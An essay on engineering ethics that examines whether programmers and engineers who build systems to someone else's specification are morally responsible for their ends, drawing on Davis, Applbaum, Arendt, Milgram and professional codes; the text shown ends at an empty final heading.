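# Are engineers morally responsible for the ends of systems they build to someone else's design?

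## The claim that implementers do not answer for ends

Engineers and programmers are often *implementers*, who turn another person's design into a working system. The *commissioner* is the employer, client or official who decides what the system is for. The system's *end* is the purpose that people make it or use it to serve. The *implementer's defence* is the claim that someone who only carries out another's design is not morally responsible for its end. Whether that claim is true is a question in engineering ethics, and it draws on older philosophical work about blame, excuses and helping others do wrong.

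Some people who build software do think this way. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2020) cites a 2011 study by Szekely in which most of the IT professionals who responded thought the legality of the systems they helped to develop or run was the responsibility of management or the clients, not their own. Langheinrich and Lahlou reported in 2003 that engineers did not feel morally responsible and thought it was not "up to them". Both findings are old and come from work on privacy, so they are better evidence that the attitude exists than of how common it is now.

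Few philosophers accept this defence. In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, Michael Davis (2010) quotes Herbert Schnädelbach, who in 1980 rejected the excuse technical people give after political catastrophes, that they "had no influence on the determination of goals".

### The argument and an example

As an argument, the defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone else chose the end and the design.
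2. The implementer only made the design work.
3. People answer only for ends they chose and features they decided.
4. So the implementer does not answer for the end.

The argument is valid. If answering for something requires having chosen or decided it, and the implementer did neither, the conclusion follows. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore show that a premise is false or that "answer for" changes meaning within the argument. Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims about a particular project and may be true of some projects and false of others, while premise 3 is a moral principle that has to hold for everybody.

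Suppose the head of a public benefits agency wants to deny claims that the agency is legally bound to pay. The official's staff write a full specification for software that stops payments, including the deadlines and the wording of the letters. One rule closes a claim if the claimant has not returned a form within ten days. The official knows that the forms often arrive later than that, and wants the rule for that reason. A programmer codes the specification faithfully, and people lose money they are legally owed.

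This example favours the defence because the programmer added nothing and left nothing out, so premises 1 and 2 look about as true as they could be. It leaves open, among other things, what the programmer knew and whether any real specification could be so complete.

A similar mechanism has existed. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a US federal appeals court case, Michigan's unemployment agency began developing software in 2011, with help from private contractors, to automate as much of the decision-making in its claims process as possible. The software used logic trees that produced a finding of fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers. The agency's aim, according to the summary, was automation, so the case resembles the ten-day rule but doesn't show the official's motive.

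Premise 3 is appealing because it seems unfair to blame people for decisions that were never theirs, and because engineers may lack the authority to override those decisions. *The Moral Responsibility of Engineers*, a chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, draws the limits of that responsibility with three questions: what engineers in particular know, how much freedom they have, and what legitimacy they have to take ethical stakes into account in their work. The third question supports the defence, because a programmer who refuses to code a lawful benefit cut because they dislike the policy is obstructing people who have the authority to set benefits. But the official in the example has no authority to deny lawful claims, so the worry about legitimacy does much less to excuse the programmer there.

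*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) takes a milder position, in which commissioners settle the large ethical questions and the development team deals with the rest. An engineer who suspects that others higher up have overlooked a major issue has a duty to check. That is sensible advice when the issue really was overlooked. But if the benefits programmer asks about the ten-day rule and the official replies that nobody overlooked anything, the programmer has fulfilled the duty and still has to decide whether to write the code.

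### Ends and malfunctions

Much of the literature on engineers' responsibility is about systems that went wrong. A standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists causes including software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability. It also discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The deaths were not the purpose of either system. The Therac-25's manufacturer, the hospitals and the programmers all wanted a machine that did not overdose patients, and more care from any of them might have helped.

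Careful programming made the benefits software more harmful, since code that crashed every second night would have harmed the claimants less. *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) describes a similar case, in which the planner Robert Moses had parkways built in New York so that buses, which mostly carried poorer and non-white residents, could not use them to reach the parks. The parkways were working as designed when they kept buses out for decades.

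The difference limits how far the malfunction cases apply. After the Therac-25 deaths, the manufacturer investigated and eventually published a detailed analysis, which Davis treats as a model of engineers taking responsibility before anyone knows who was at fault. But engineers who investigated the benefits software would find that it conforms to its specification.

The defence also differs from the familiar claim that technology is neutral, according to which the maker of scissors doesn't control whether they are used to cut paper or stab someone. Davis points out that even if this claim is true, it covers only misuse and leaves engineers responsible for "uses for which the technology was designed". The benefits software was designed to stop payments, so its programmer cannot plead neutrality and has to rely on the division of labour, arguing that other people chose that purpose.

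### Senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has many senses, and the defence can be correct in one but not in another. Davis distinguishes nine, without claiming that the list is complete.

| Sense in Davis's list | Applied to the benefits software |
|---|---|
| Simple causation | The programmer's code is among the causes of the stopped payments |
| Faulty causation | The programmer helped to cause them and was at fault in doing so |
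| Good causation | The programmer gets the credit for software that runs without errors |
| Competency | The programmer is a rational adult whom others can rely on |
| Power | The programmer has the skill to build the system and to see what its rules do |
| Office | The official is the person in charge |
| Domain of tasks | The programmer's job is to turn the specification into code |
| Liability | The programmer should accept blame, apologise or pay |
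| Accountability | The programmer should explain what happened |

Davis observes that technology and organisations do not undermine responsibility in its more or less factual senses (cause, competency, power, office and task). However large the organisation, the programmer is still a cause of what the code does. The dispute is about responsibility as liability and as accountability.

Five senses of *responsibility* matter most for the implementer's defence. The table defines *cause* and *task*. The benefits programmer has met every responsibility in the task sense, so "I did my job" is true, but it does not settle whether the programmer is to blame. *Accountability* means owing others an explanation or justification of what one did, whether or not one is to blame. *Blameworthiness* means deserving moral criticism for a wrong. Davis does not list it separately, but puts the fault under faulty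 causation and the duty to accept blame under liability. *Legal liability* is separate because a legal system can impose it without fault. Davis mentions strict liability, where causing the harm is enough; vicarious liability, where the fault is somebody else's; and surety, where a contract is enough.

In the Michigan case, builders as well as officials faced legal claims. An opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan records that the plaintiffs sued the agency and some of its staff, and also two contractors and their employees who "played key roles" in developing and implementing the system. The court dismissed several individual defendants and several counts and let other claims go ahead. Being sued does not make someone liable, and neither a lawsuit nor a finding of liability settles whether a programmer deserves moral criticism.

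The vocabulary is not standard, and "accountability" causes the most confusion. Many philosophers, following Gary Watson, use it to mean openness to blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a different use among managers. A RACI matrix is a chart that lists the people on a project as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. The "responsible" people do the work, and exactly one person, who has the authority to say yes or no, is "accountable". On such a chart the programmer is responsible and the official is accountable. A programmer who has worked with these charts for years may therefore find the implementer's defence obvious, even though "accountable" on the chart means only having the authority to approve the work.

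### The usual conditions for blame

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is to blame for an outcome only if they helped cause it, had control over what they did, and knew or should have known what would result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses only the control and knowledge conditions, while Davis finds four conditions in the literature, the fourth being rationality.

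The benefits programmer clearly satisfies the causal condition, since the payments stop when the code runs. The programmer has only partial control, being unable to change what the official wants but able to refuse to write the software, perhaps losing a job as a result. Davis stresses the difference here between "no choice" and "no attractive choice".

Knowledge is harder to assess because there are several things to know. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John would plausibly have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong and what might follow. Some philosophers add that he would have to be aware of an alternative. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, unless the mistake was his own fault, for example because he threw away the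 operating booklet unread. The benefits programmer certainly knows that the code closes a claim after ten days without a form, but may not learn from the specification that this will stop payments people are legally due.

None of these lists includes having chosen the end. Premise 3 is therefore stricter than the ordinary account of blame and needs its own argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing puts the usual control condition as "some control over the outcome", and a person can have some control over an outcome that somebody else picked. A defender therefore can't derive Premise 3 from that condition merely by saying that the official controlled the end and the programmer did not.

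Davis doubts that the usual conditions for responsibility are strictly necessary. In one example, a bystander could easily save a drowning child but does nothing. Davis holds that the bystander has not caused the death, since the child would have drowned if the bystander had never been there, yet people blame the bystander anyway. In another, a careful driver hits a cat that runs out from between parked cars. The driver could not have known or avoided it, but still ought to stop and see what can be done. Davis concludes that the conditions are reasons that strengthen or weaken a case for responsibility. The drowning child is a good counterexample to the causal condition, at least if one accepts Davis's view that the bystander's inaction is not a cause. The cat example supports a weaker claim, since hardly anyone would blame the driver, even though the driver owes a response.

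Psychologists have tended to treat causation, responsibility and blame as a sequence. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models assign blame, adopts their view that each presupposes the one before it but does not automatically follow from it. Davis's bystander is a problem for the claim that responsibility presupposes causation. The step from responsibility to blame is the one that matters for the implementer, because a person can be responsible in some sense and still have a complete excuse.

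### Accountability without blame

The philosopher of law R. A. Duff gives the clearest case of this in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). A car owner comes home to find the car badly damaged, and someone admits to driving into it. The owner should not blame the driver straight away, because a small boy may have run into the road or the steering may have failed despite proper maintenance. But the owner can expect an explanation, and can criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. Duff uses "answerability" for owing an explanation and "liability" for being open to blame. These terms correspond closely to accountability and blameworthiness. Duff argues that moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that people must answer even for harm they cause by faultless accident. Duff adds in *Excuses, Moral and Legal* that someone who offers an excuse of this sort admits responsibility and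 denies only liability to blame.

Suppose a claimant who has lost a month's rent asks the programmer about it, and the programmer replies, "I coded what they gave me." If that is an excuse, then by offering it the programmer has done what an accountable person does. The excuse may be good enough to remove all blame, but the claimant can still reasonably ask which rule closed the claim, who wrote it, and whether the programmer ever queried it. Davis similarly concludes that ignorance of what their work would lead to may free engineers from blame, but that they "still owe an accounting for what happened".

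The programmer may go further and deny responsibility altogether. Duff allows for such replies, for example "it was Jones, not I, who drove into your car". The implementer's version is that the official, not the programmer, denied the claim. Duff's strict answerability does not refute this, because it covers harms that people cause by their own actions, and the dispute is about whose action the denial was. But someone who was not driving had no part in the collision, whereas the programmer wrote the rule that closed the claim and must at least explain writing it.

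Holding the programmer accountable is also difficult in practice. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can pose questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. The programmer's usual forum is the employer, who is satisfied, and claimants may never learn the programmer's name. The programmer can still owe an explanation even if nobody is in a position to demand it.

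### Where the premises are open to challenge

Most of the remaining dispute is about premise 3, that people answer only for ends they chose and features they decided. Orders and job roles might support the premise if an instruction moves responsibility from the person who obeys to the person who gives it. The premise might fail for engineers if, as Davis holds, they have taken on a professional responsibility for more than they chose. It would be false as stated if people can be complicit, meaning responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

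Premise 2, that the implementer only made the design work, is open to challenge wherever the specification was silent and the programmer filled the gap. The question is then whether the programmer is an author of the wrong, meaning responsible for it as their own act or as the result of their own decisions about what is done. Knowledge and intention bear on premise 1, because a programmer who finds out what the ten-day rule is for and carries on may have adopted the official's end. Premise 1 also assumes that some identifiable person chose the end. In a large agency, one office may set a savings target, another may draft the rules and a third may approve them, without anyone choosing the denial of lawful claims as an end.

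The argument that someone else would have built the system is separate from the three premises. It concerns whether the programmer's contribution made any difference, and defenders can still use it if premise 3 fails. Neither factual premise fits machine-learning systems well, because builders often finish a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen what to use it for, and they have no full specification of its behaviour to implement faithfully.

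## Whether orders and job roles excuse

A benefits agency needs staff who act on decisions they did not make. If each programmer coded only the rules they agreed with, two claimants in the same position would get different answers depending on who wrote which part of the software. The legislature could no longer change the policy by changing the law, and auditors could not learn what the software did by reading the approved specification. Faithful implementation therefore protects claimants as well as officials. The programmer also has no authority to set benefits and has usually not heard the budget arguments or legal advice behind a rule.

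The best argument that a role changes what its holder is responsible for appeals to a "division of moral labor", which the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum discusses in *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000). Under this arrangement, people in professional roles consider only some of the reasons that bear on whether an action is right. Which reasons they consider depends on the role, and they set aside their personal convictions so that anyone in the role would act alike. Defenders say that the institution as a whole takes every reason into account, even though no one inside it does. In the agency's case, the legislature would consider fairness and cost, the lawyers legality, the appeal tribunal individual mistakes, and the programmer whether the code works.

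Applbaum raises a factual and a conceptual difficulty. The factual one is that somebody has to specify the mechanism that turns everyone's partial attention into a good result, and show that it works in the case at hand. It does not work for the ten-day rule. The official wants the rule because it denies people money they are owed, and a lawyer who reviews the specification will see an ordinary deadline. The conceptual difficulty is that an act can be wrong even if a good institution permits it. It may be good for a society to contain many conflicting beliefs, but that gives nobody a reason to spread a claim they think is false. Applbaum is writing about lawyers, politicians and managers, whose roles set them against opponents. Most programmers have no opponent, but the conceptual point still applies to them.

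### The executioner of Paris

Applbaum tests the argument that job roles excuse what people do in them on Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris before and during the French Revolution. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who later beheaded him. Sanson then served the revolutionary factions in turn, often executing the people he had worked for, and no one ever prosecuted him for the executions.

Applbaum's article *Professional Detachment* (1995) reconstructs an argument that the executioner Sanson and the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier could have had. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, *Session 26: Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* (2012), summarise the exchange. Mercier first charges Sanson with killing for money, and Sanson answers that doctors and soldiers get paid too. Sanson then appeals to the rule of law, arguing that the tribunal decides who dies and the executioner carries out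 the decision. If he let his own opinion of each sentence interfere, he would be replacing law with whim. He adds that people who approve of capital punishment can't consistently condemn the man who performs it, because he acts in their name and on their instructions.

Mercier replies that the law may require executions but does not require anyone to become an executioner, and that a man who kills for every regime has no integrity. Sanson denies that he is a mere instrument. He says that he serves public order, and that without an official executioner there would be mobs. If the state became so unstable that carrying out its sentences no longer kept order, he would resign. In his view, he must judge whether the role is worthy over a whole career, and once he has accepted it he can't pick among the acts it requires.

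His cleverest argument is that if Sanson refused the sentences he disagreed with, he would be personally endorsing every execution he did perform, which would make him an assassin rather than an executioner. A programmer could similarly argue that refusing the rules they dislike would make every rule they did code their own.

Mercier answers that he is only asking Sanson to refuse some of the killings his role requires, not to kill anyone outside it. This reply seems right for programmers. Someone who refuses to code a rule because it withholds money the law grants has not thereby endorsed every other rule in the system. They have set a minimum standard, which is hard to call a whim because it comes from the law.

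Sanson's defence also depends on an authorised decision, which the benefits programmer lacks. Sanson would execute an innocent person, but only after a court had passed sentence. A lawful benefit cut would give the programmer such a decision, but even then Applbaum doesn't think the role always settles what its holder should do. He discusses British civil servants, who often say that their role obliges them to set aside their own moral objections. Applbaum argues that public servants have to judge whether a policy is just and whether it is legitimate, and that those judgments will sometimes justify disobeying.

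### Professional descriptions of an act

Sanson also argues that any vengeful citizen could have killed Robespierre, but only the executioner could *execute* him. The role seems to have created a new kind of act, with its own rules, that is exempt from the ordinary rule against killing.

Applbaum finds the same redescription in other professions. Lawyers who deliberately cause a false belief call it zealous advocacy, and businesspeople who break a promise call it non-performance of a contract. Applbaum argues that the old description stays true alongside the new one. The man under the guillotine has been killed as well as executed, and the lawyer who advocated zealously has also deceived someone. If the new description replaced the old one, it would make no sense to ask how a role can permit what would otherwise be wrong, because the act would have no description apart from the role. Since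 both descriptions fit, people can judge the act under either.

In the benefits case, the programmer implemented a requirement and, in doing so, wrote the rule that stops people's payments. "I only implemented the requirement" is accurate, but it leaves out the description the claimant cares about.

Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone manipulates and harms others for their own advantage. In Roland, the same manipulations and harms occur, but each person acts as a trustee for someone else and takes pride in serving that client faithfully. It is hard to see why the people they harm should feel any better about living in Roland. The trustees' promises to serve do not excuse them either, because a promise to wrong a third party, such as a contract killer's, has no moral force.

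This argument shows only that an act which remains a killing or a stopped payment needs a justification that addresses the killing or the stopped payment itself. A surgeon who operates also cuts a person open, but does nothing wrong, because the surgeon has a justification for the cutting. Sanson may have had one for some of his executions. The programmer would need a reason for leaving people without money they are owed, and the job description does not contain one.

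### Cogs and superior orders

Sanson insists that he is more than an instrument, but other people have said in their defence that they were only instruments. Hannah Arendt discusses this excuse in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture that the *Montréal Review* reprinted in 2023. Arendt had reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem. Eichmann was the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and his defence presented him as a small cog.

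Arendt accepts that anyone who describes how a bureaucracy works has to treat its members as replaceable cogs. But a court tries a person, and if the defendant answers that the system did it, the court will ask, "And why, if you please, did you become a cog". Treating Eichmann as a cog explains how the deportations worked but not why he took part in them.

Arendt also objects to the word "obedience". A child obeys, she says, but an adult who does as a leader asks is supporting the leader, who could accomplish nothing alone. She therefore thinks people who followed orders should be asked why they gave their support. Her argument fits the benefits official, who cannot stop any payments by software until somebody writes it. It fits less well if "support" means sharing the official's aims, because a programmer may want the agency to pay people promptly, hate the ten-day rule, and code it to stay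 out of trouble. The argument still holds if "support" means knowingly supplying what the project needs.

The programmer is worse placed than Sanson to recognize what his work does to people. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Applbaum denies that Sanson was another Eichmann, partly because the executioner could see what he was doing and was so notorious that people kept asking him to explain himself. A programmer who writes code to "close inactive claims" may never have to picture a claimant, and is unlikely to meet one.

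International law rejects obedience to orders as an excuse, with one condition. The *Nuremberg Principles*, which the United Nations' International Law Commission formulated in 1950, state the law that the Nuremberg tribunal applied to Nazi leaders. Under Principle IV, as given in the United Nations' *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The principle concerns crimes under international law, so it does not govern benefits software, but its reasoning is useful here. An order never excuses by itself, but the absence of a moral choice can, for instance because of a threat against the person who refuses. Such a threat would excuse equally if it came from a stranger.

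Courts have also asked whether a subordinate could have recognised that an order was criminal. Arendt quotes an Israeli military court's view that the unlawfulness should fly over the order "like a black flag". She thought this test failed in Nazi Germany, where criminal orders were the norm. The test is also hard to apply in an ordinary public agency, because nearly all instructions there are lawful and the ten-day rule looks like the rest of them. A programmer who codes the rule in good faith may therefore be excused by ignorance, but loses that excuse on learning why the official wants it.

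In *The Nazi Engineers*, Katz (2011) writes about the engineers and architects who designed the machinery of the Nazi death camps. The camps were highly efficient, so these people were good engineers in the technical sense. Katz wants students to recognise and avoid the justifications they used. He describes their mistake as embracing the evil ideology that underlay the things they made. For Katz, the basic question for engineering ethics is how engineers can know that the values they build into their products are good. If that is right, many of these engineers were not merely following orders, because they shared the aims of those who commissioned their work.

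Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later armaments minister, offered a different justification. Forsgren's *The Architecture of Evil* (2012) collects his statements. In a 1944 memorandum to Hitler, Speer called his task "an unpolitical one". He later wrote that the regime had expected him to confine himself to "the job of building", and at his trial he claimed that almost any other architect would have done what he did. He also admitted exploiting the technician's "often blind devotion to his task" among his subordinates.

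By one biographer's figures, Speer directed a workforce of 28 million, 6 million of whom had been brought to Germany by force. Yet he described himself as a technician with a job to do, which suggests how little that description reveals about a person's actual power. He was also able to disobey orders. When Hitler ordered him in March 1945 to destroy Germany's industry and infrastructure, Speer travelled the country persuading commanders not to do it, at some risk to his life. He refused that order, whose victims would have been Germans, but by his own admission he had raised no humane objection to forced labour.

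### Constraint and dependence on a job

Most engineers face nothing like this, but they work in organisations that limit what they can decide. Davis calls the resulting excuse the argument from institutional constraint. In this argument, managers, customers and markets set the budget, schedule and goal. Only one plan is possible by the time the work reaches the engineer, so the engineer who prepares it had "no choice".

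Davis has three replies. First, an engineer with no attractive choice still has a choice, and this one could always have declined to prepare the plan, however ruinous that would have been. Second, employers hire engineers for their judgment, which is needed only where there are at least two ways to do the work. If there were only one, the employer could have used a technician. Third, Davis reports from watching engineers at work that many of their decisions are final in practice, because superiors rarely examine them closely unless something is obviously wrong.

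The second and third replies work against engineers who claim to have decided nothing when they in fact decided a good deal. They do not apply to the benefits programmer, who received a complete specification and is a technician in Davis's sense. The case against that programmer rests on the first reply, which shows only that they could have refused. That is not enough for blame, which also depends on how much harm refusing would have brought them. A bank clerk with a gun to their head could also refuse to open the safe, but no one blames the clerk for opening it.

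Davis says that an engineer can quit at any time by giving notice, and early codes of engineering ethics told members to leave an enterprise that proved questionable. It is fair to expect this of someone with savings and other job offers, but a programmer cannot leave so freely if their visa lapses with the job or their child's treatment depends on the employer's insurance.

Arendt is strict about pressure of this kind. She compares the circumstances a system imposes on people to poverty, which a court may treat as mitigating a crime but not as excusing it. She quotes Mary McCarthy's remark that someone who says "Kill your friend or I will kill you" is only tempting you. In Arendt's view, such a threat may legally excuse the killing but does not justify it. Similarly, fear of dismissal can't make it right to stop lawful payments, but it can make the programmer less blameworthy for doing so.

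How much a threat reduces the programmer's blame depends largely on how the loss they avoid compares with the losses the code will cause. Suppose the ten-day rule will cost 3,000 people a month's rent each. A programmer who writes it to avoid a month out of work has a weak excuse, because that loss is about the same size as the one the code imposes on each of those people. A programmer who would face deportation to a dangerous country for refusing has a much stronger one. The excuse also weakens with time, because someone who could not afford to leave in the first week may since have had two years to look for another job. It also covers only what the threat made them do. Fear of dismissal may excuse the programmer for writing the rule, but not for suggesting that the deadline be shortened to seven days.

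Powerlessness is a separate excuse. Arendt accepts it when it is complete, but she is defending people who withdrew from public life under Hitler and did nothing to overthrow him. Their powerlessness excuses them for failing to stop the crimes. Similarly, a programmer who could not have changed the official's mind is not to blame for failing to change it, but they still have to explain why they wrote the code.

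### Experiments on obedience

Many people obey orders even when they would lose nothing by refusing. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, the psychologist Stanley Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, including engineers, for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and gave him what seemed to be a stronger electric shock for every wrong answer, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was acting. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after 315 volts he made no sound. When a man hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

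In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 40 men were told to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. No one stopped before 300 volts, and 26 continued to 450, the maximum. Psychology students at Yale had predicted, on average, that about 1 percent would. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered as they continued. The experimenter had no power to punish them, and they had been promised their $4.50 payment whatever happened.

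The experimenter's last phrase was a version of the "no choice" argument. It was false, since fourteen men stopped. Even so, the result should make people less harsh in blaming those who obeyed. If nearly two thirds of ordinary men carry on under only verbal pressure, refusing is harder than it looks from outside, and critics who are certain they would have refused should be less certain.

The benefits programmer has less excuse for going along than Milgram's subjects did. They had minutes to think, believed that the learner had volunteered, and had heard from a scientist that the shocks would cause no permanent damage. The programmer has weeks to think and can talk to colleagues, and the claimants did not volunteer. But the programmer is also further from the victims, and distance seems to make compliance easier. Scientific American reports that when Milgram put the subject in the same room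 as the learner, the share who obeyed fell to 40 percent. In a pilot where the learner gave no feedback, almost everyone went to 450 volts, and a version in which subjects assisted without pressing the switch produced similar results.

Milgram measured what people did under orders, and more recent work has measured how acting under orders feels. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues tested pairs of female students who took turns as "agent" and "victim". In one group, the agent could press a key to take five pence from her partner. In the other, she could earn five pence by giving her partner a real, painful electric shock. For 60 trials the agent chose freely while the experimenter looked away. For another 60, the experimenter stood beside her and told her each time what to do.

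A tone followed every key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay. The estimate indirectly measures the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. People judge the delay to be shorter when they act intentionally than when somebody else moves their finger. Among the 58 women whose data the researchers kept, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 under orders. The estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those the women gave when the experimenter pressed their finger down.

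A second experiment with 20 women found a similar gap, and also a weaker brain response to the tone under orders. Asked afterwards how responsible they had felt, the women gave average ratings of 87 percent for free choice, 35 percent for acting on orders and 18 percent for having their finger pressed. In the first experiment the free trials always came before the ordered ones, so the sequence could explain part of that experiment's gap. But the women in the second experiment also reported feeling much less responsible under orders.

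These results make it more believable that people who plead orders are sincere. A programmer who says "it didn't feel like my decision" may be describing the experience accurately. But Caspar and colleagues rightly say that their finding does not legitimise Nuremberg-type defences. Orders changed how the act felt, but the agent still pressed the key herself and knew what it would do to her partner. The delay estimates also lengthened whether the order was to harm the partner or to spare her, so they reflect being told what to do, not whether the act was wrong.

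Feelings of guilt are also unreliable because people can have them without being guilty. Arendt recalls that in postwar Germany many people who had done nothing announced how guilty they felt, while very few of the criminals showed remorse. The feeling could still affect blame indirectly. If acting on instructions makes people attend less to the consequences, they may find it harder to notice that they ought to stop, which would make them somewhat less blameworthy. But a person who knows about this effect can guard against it, for instance by asking who will lose money under the rule before starting work.

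A follow-up study gives another reason not to infer how responsible people are from how responsible they feel. In *Only giving orders*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) added a third participant, a "commander" who told the agent when to shock the victim, and tested whether the sense of agency passes from the person who receives an order to the person who gives it. The sense of agency fell in the agents, as before, but also in the commanders. If feeling less responsible meant being less responsible, an official and a programmer could both reduce their blame for the stopped payments by having one give the order and the other carry it out.

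## What engineers have promised as a profession

A job role does not excuse the person who holds it, and belonging to a profession might make that person responsible for more than other employees are. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a university textbook chapter, teaches the usual view that engineers have special moral responsibilities beyond those of law and common morality. On this view, engineers and computer scientists are committed above all to protecting and promoting public welfare.

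In *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, Whitbeck (2004) contrasts these professional responsibilities with "official" ones, which belong to a job and pass to whoever holds it next. A job description could require unethical conduct, but an engineer in that job would still have a professional responsibility to draw attention to safety problems. If programmers also have professional responsibilities, the benefits programmer may owe claimants something that the agency's other staff do not.

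### The power to do harm

The philosopher Kenneth Alpern argued in 1983 that everyone should take due care not to contribute to serious harm, and that engineers owe more care because they can do more damage. Davis cites Alpern as an early example of applying to engineering the idea that power brings responsibility. Alpern's principle is the same for everybody, so it doesn't depend on an oath or licence. A clerk who wrongly closes a claim harms one household, but a programmer who writes the ten-day rule closes every late claim in the state, so the programmer has to be more careful.

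For Alpern, due care means finding out what harm might result, taking precautions against it and being ready to make sacrifices to reduce the risk. The benefits programmer could check how long the forms take to arrive and propose counting the ten days from the date of posting. If the official refused, the programmer might have to risk losing their job.

Engineers often reply that they have little say over what happens to their designs. Alpern answers that they have some control even when someone else makes the final decision. A dangerous product harms people both because somebody decided to use the design and because engineers drew it up and submitted it. If the engineers had refused, there would have been no design to use. Alpern doesn't expect them to face the consequences of refusal alone, and wants regulators, courts and professional organisations to support them, if necessary by censure,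 boycott or strike.

The principle sets how careful engineers must be about harm, but not which harms are justified. Tax software takes money from people, and a court's case-management system helps send people to prison. Somebody has to decide whether these harms are acceptable, and it isn't obvious that the programmer should.

### Florman's case for leaving ends to society

Samuel Florman, an American engineer and essayist, thought that society should choose ends through law and politics rather than rely on its engineers' consciences to decide what gets built. He thought engineers should do competent work without imposing their own morals. But he also writes in *Sampler*, a selection of quotations from his books, "Of course I want engineers to be moral", and he wants young engineers to serve the public interest as they see it.

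His worry about unelected experts is serious. Engineers disagree about nuclear power and border surveillance as much as anyone else. Voters can remove a minister whose energy policy they dislike, but they cannot remove engineers who refuse to build the power stations. If those engineers refused together, a small, unrepresentative group would have a veto over what everyone else may have. Alpern's strikes and boycotts make this problem worse, because a whole profession can stop a lawful project that a single resignation would only delay. Programmers who could block a cruel benefits rule could also block a generous one.

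Engineers' training gives them no special authority on ends either. Davis quotes a 1978 essay in which Florman points out that the designer of a rapid transit line cannot also be an expert in acoustics, urban planning and the habits of woodland birds. Florman adds that engineers will not do their best work if they are "excessively apprehensive" about the consequences of every move.

This argument is persuasive for lawful policies on which reasonable people disagree. But Florman wants engineers to defer to the public, and the ten-day rule defeats a choice the public has already made through its legislature, so a programmer who shares his view has a reason to oppose it. Deferring to the public is also different from deferring to a commissioner, since many commissioners are companies whose managers nobody elected either.

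Florman's division of labour also needs laws that cover the case. Coeckelbergh (2006), in *Regulation or Responsibility?*, discusses rules that prescribe exact measures, such as a set number of sprinklers for a given distance. Such rules are based on past experience, which may not fit future cases, and engineers may follow them without thinking about their aim. British safety regulators have therefore moved towards setting goals and letting firms choose and justify the measures. That system works only if engineers care about the goal. Florman could accept this, since the regulator still chooses the goal. He would find it harder to accept Coeckelbergh's further point that, in practice, managers do not simply set goals for engineers to meet.

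Sometimes the choice arguably belongs to the people who will use the product. In the 1970s Ford sold the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, without a protective part that would have cost about $11. Schlossberger, in *The Right to an Unsafe Car?*, accepts that consumers' choices may sometimes count for more than an engineer's commitment to safety. But he thinks it is worth losing the chance to save $11 to have engineers who put safety first and so resist market pressure. This is a good reason for a professional commitment that occasionally overrides a customer's choice. Claimants are in a weaker position than car buyers, since they cannot take their claim to an agency with better software.

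### Responsibility that engineers have taken on

Davis thinks the main question for engineers is "what responsibility have we taken on?" He holds that a profession largely creates its own responsibilities through voluntary acts. He illustrates this with a joke about a priest, a lawyer and an engineer facing the guillotine. The blade sticks for the priest and then for the lawyer, and the executioner lets both go. The engineer looks up and shouts that he can see the problem. He had no duty to repair a machine he hadn't built, but he took on responsibility for it by speaking up.

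Davis argues that, outside the joke, engineers gain from behaving like this. People trust them with machinery because they accept responsibilities that others avoid, and that trust has made engineering a relatively lucrative occupation. He treats codes of ethics as evidence, though not decisive evidence, of what engineers have accepted. One example is the early rule about leaving questionable enterprises in the American Institute of Electrical Engineers' 1912 code.

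If Davis is right, premise 3 of the implementer's defence is false for anyone who has made such a commitment. People can be responsible for things they did not choose if they have agreed to look after them. For example, a babysitter who sleeps through a fire is still at fault, even if someone else started it.

The account also partly answers Florman's worry. An engineer who follows a published code is not imposing private morals on a client without warning, because the client could have read the code before hiring the engineer. But the profession wrote the code without asking voters, so a code that required engineers to support particular lawful policies would still be open to Florman's objection, however many engineers had agreed to it.

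Davis's view awkwardly implies that a profession that promises little owes little. Davis declines to say whether engineers have taken on too much or too little. If programmers founded a society whose code made members answerable only for matching the specification, they would have no professional duty about ends. They would still have the duty Alpern describes, because people cannot release themselves from ordinary morality by agreeing to ignore it. Professional promises can therefore only add to the duties an implementer already has.

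### What the codes require

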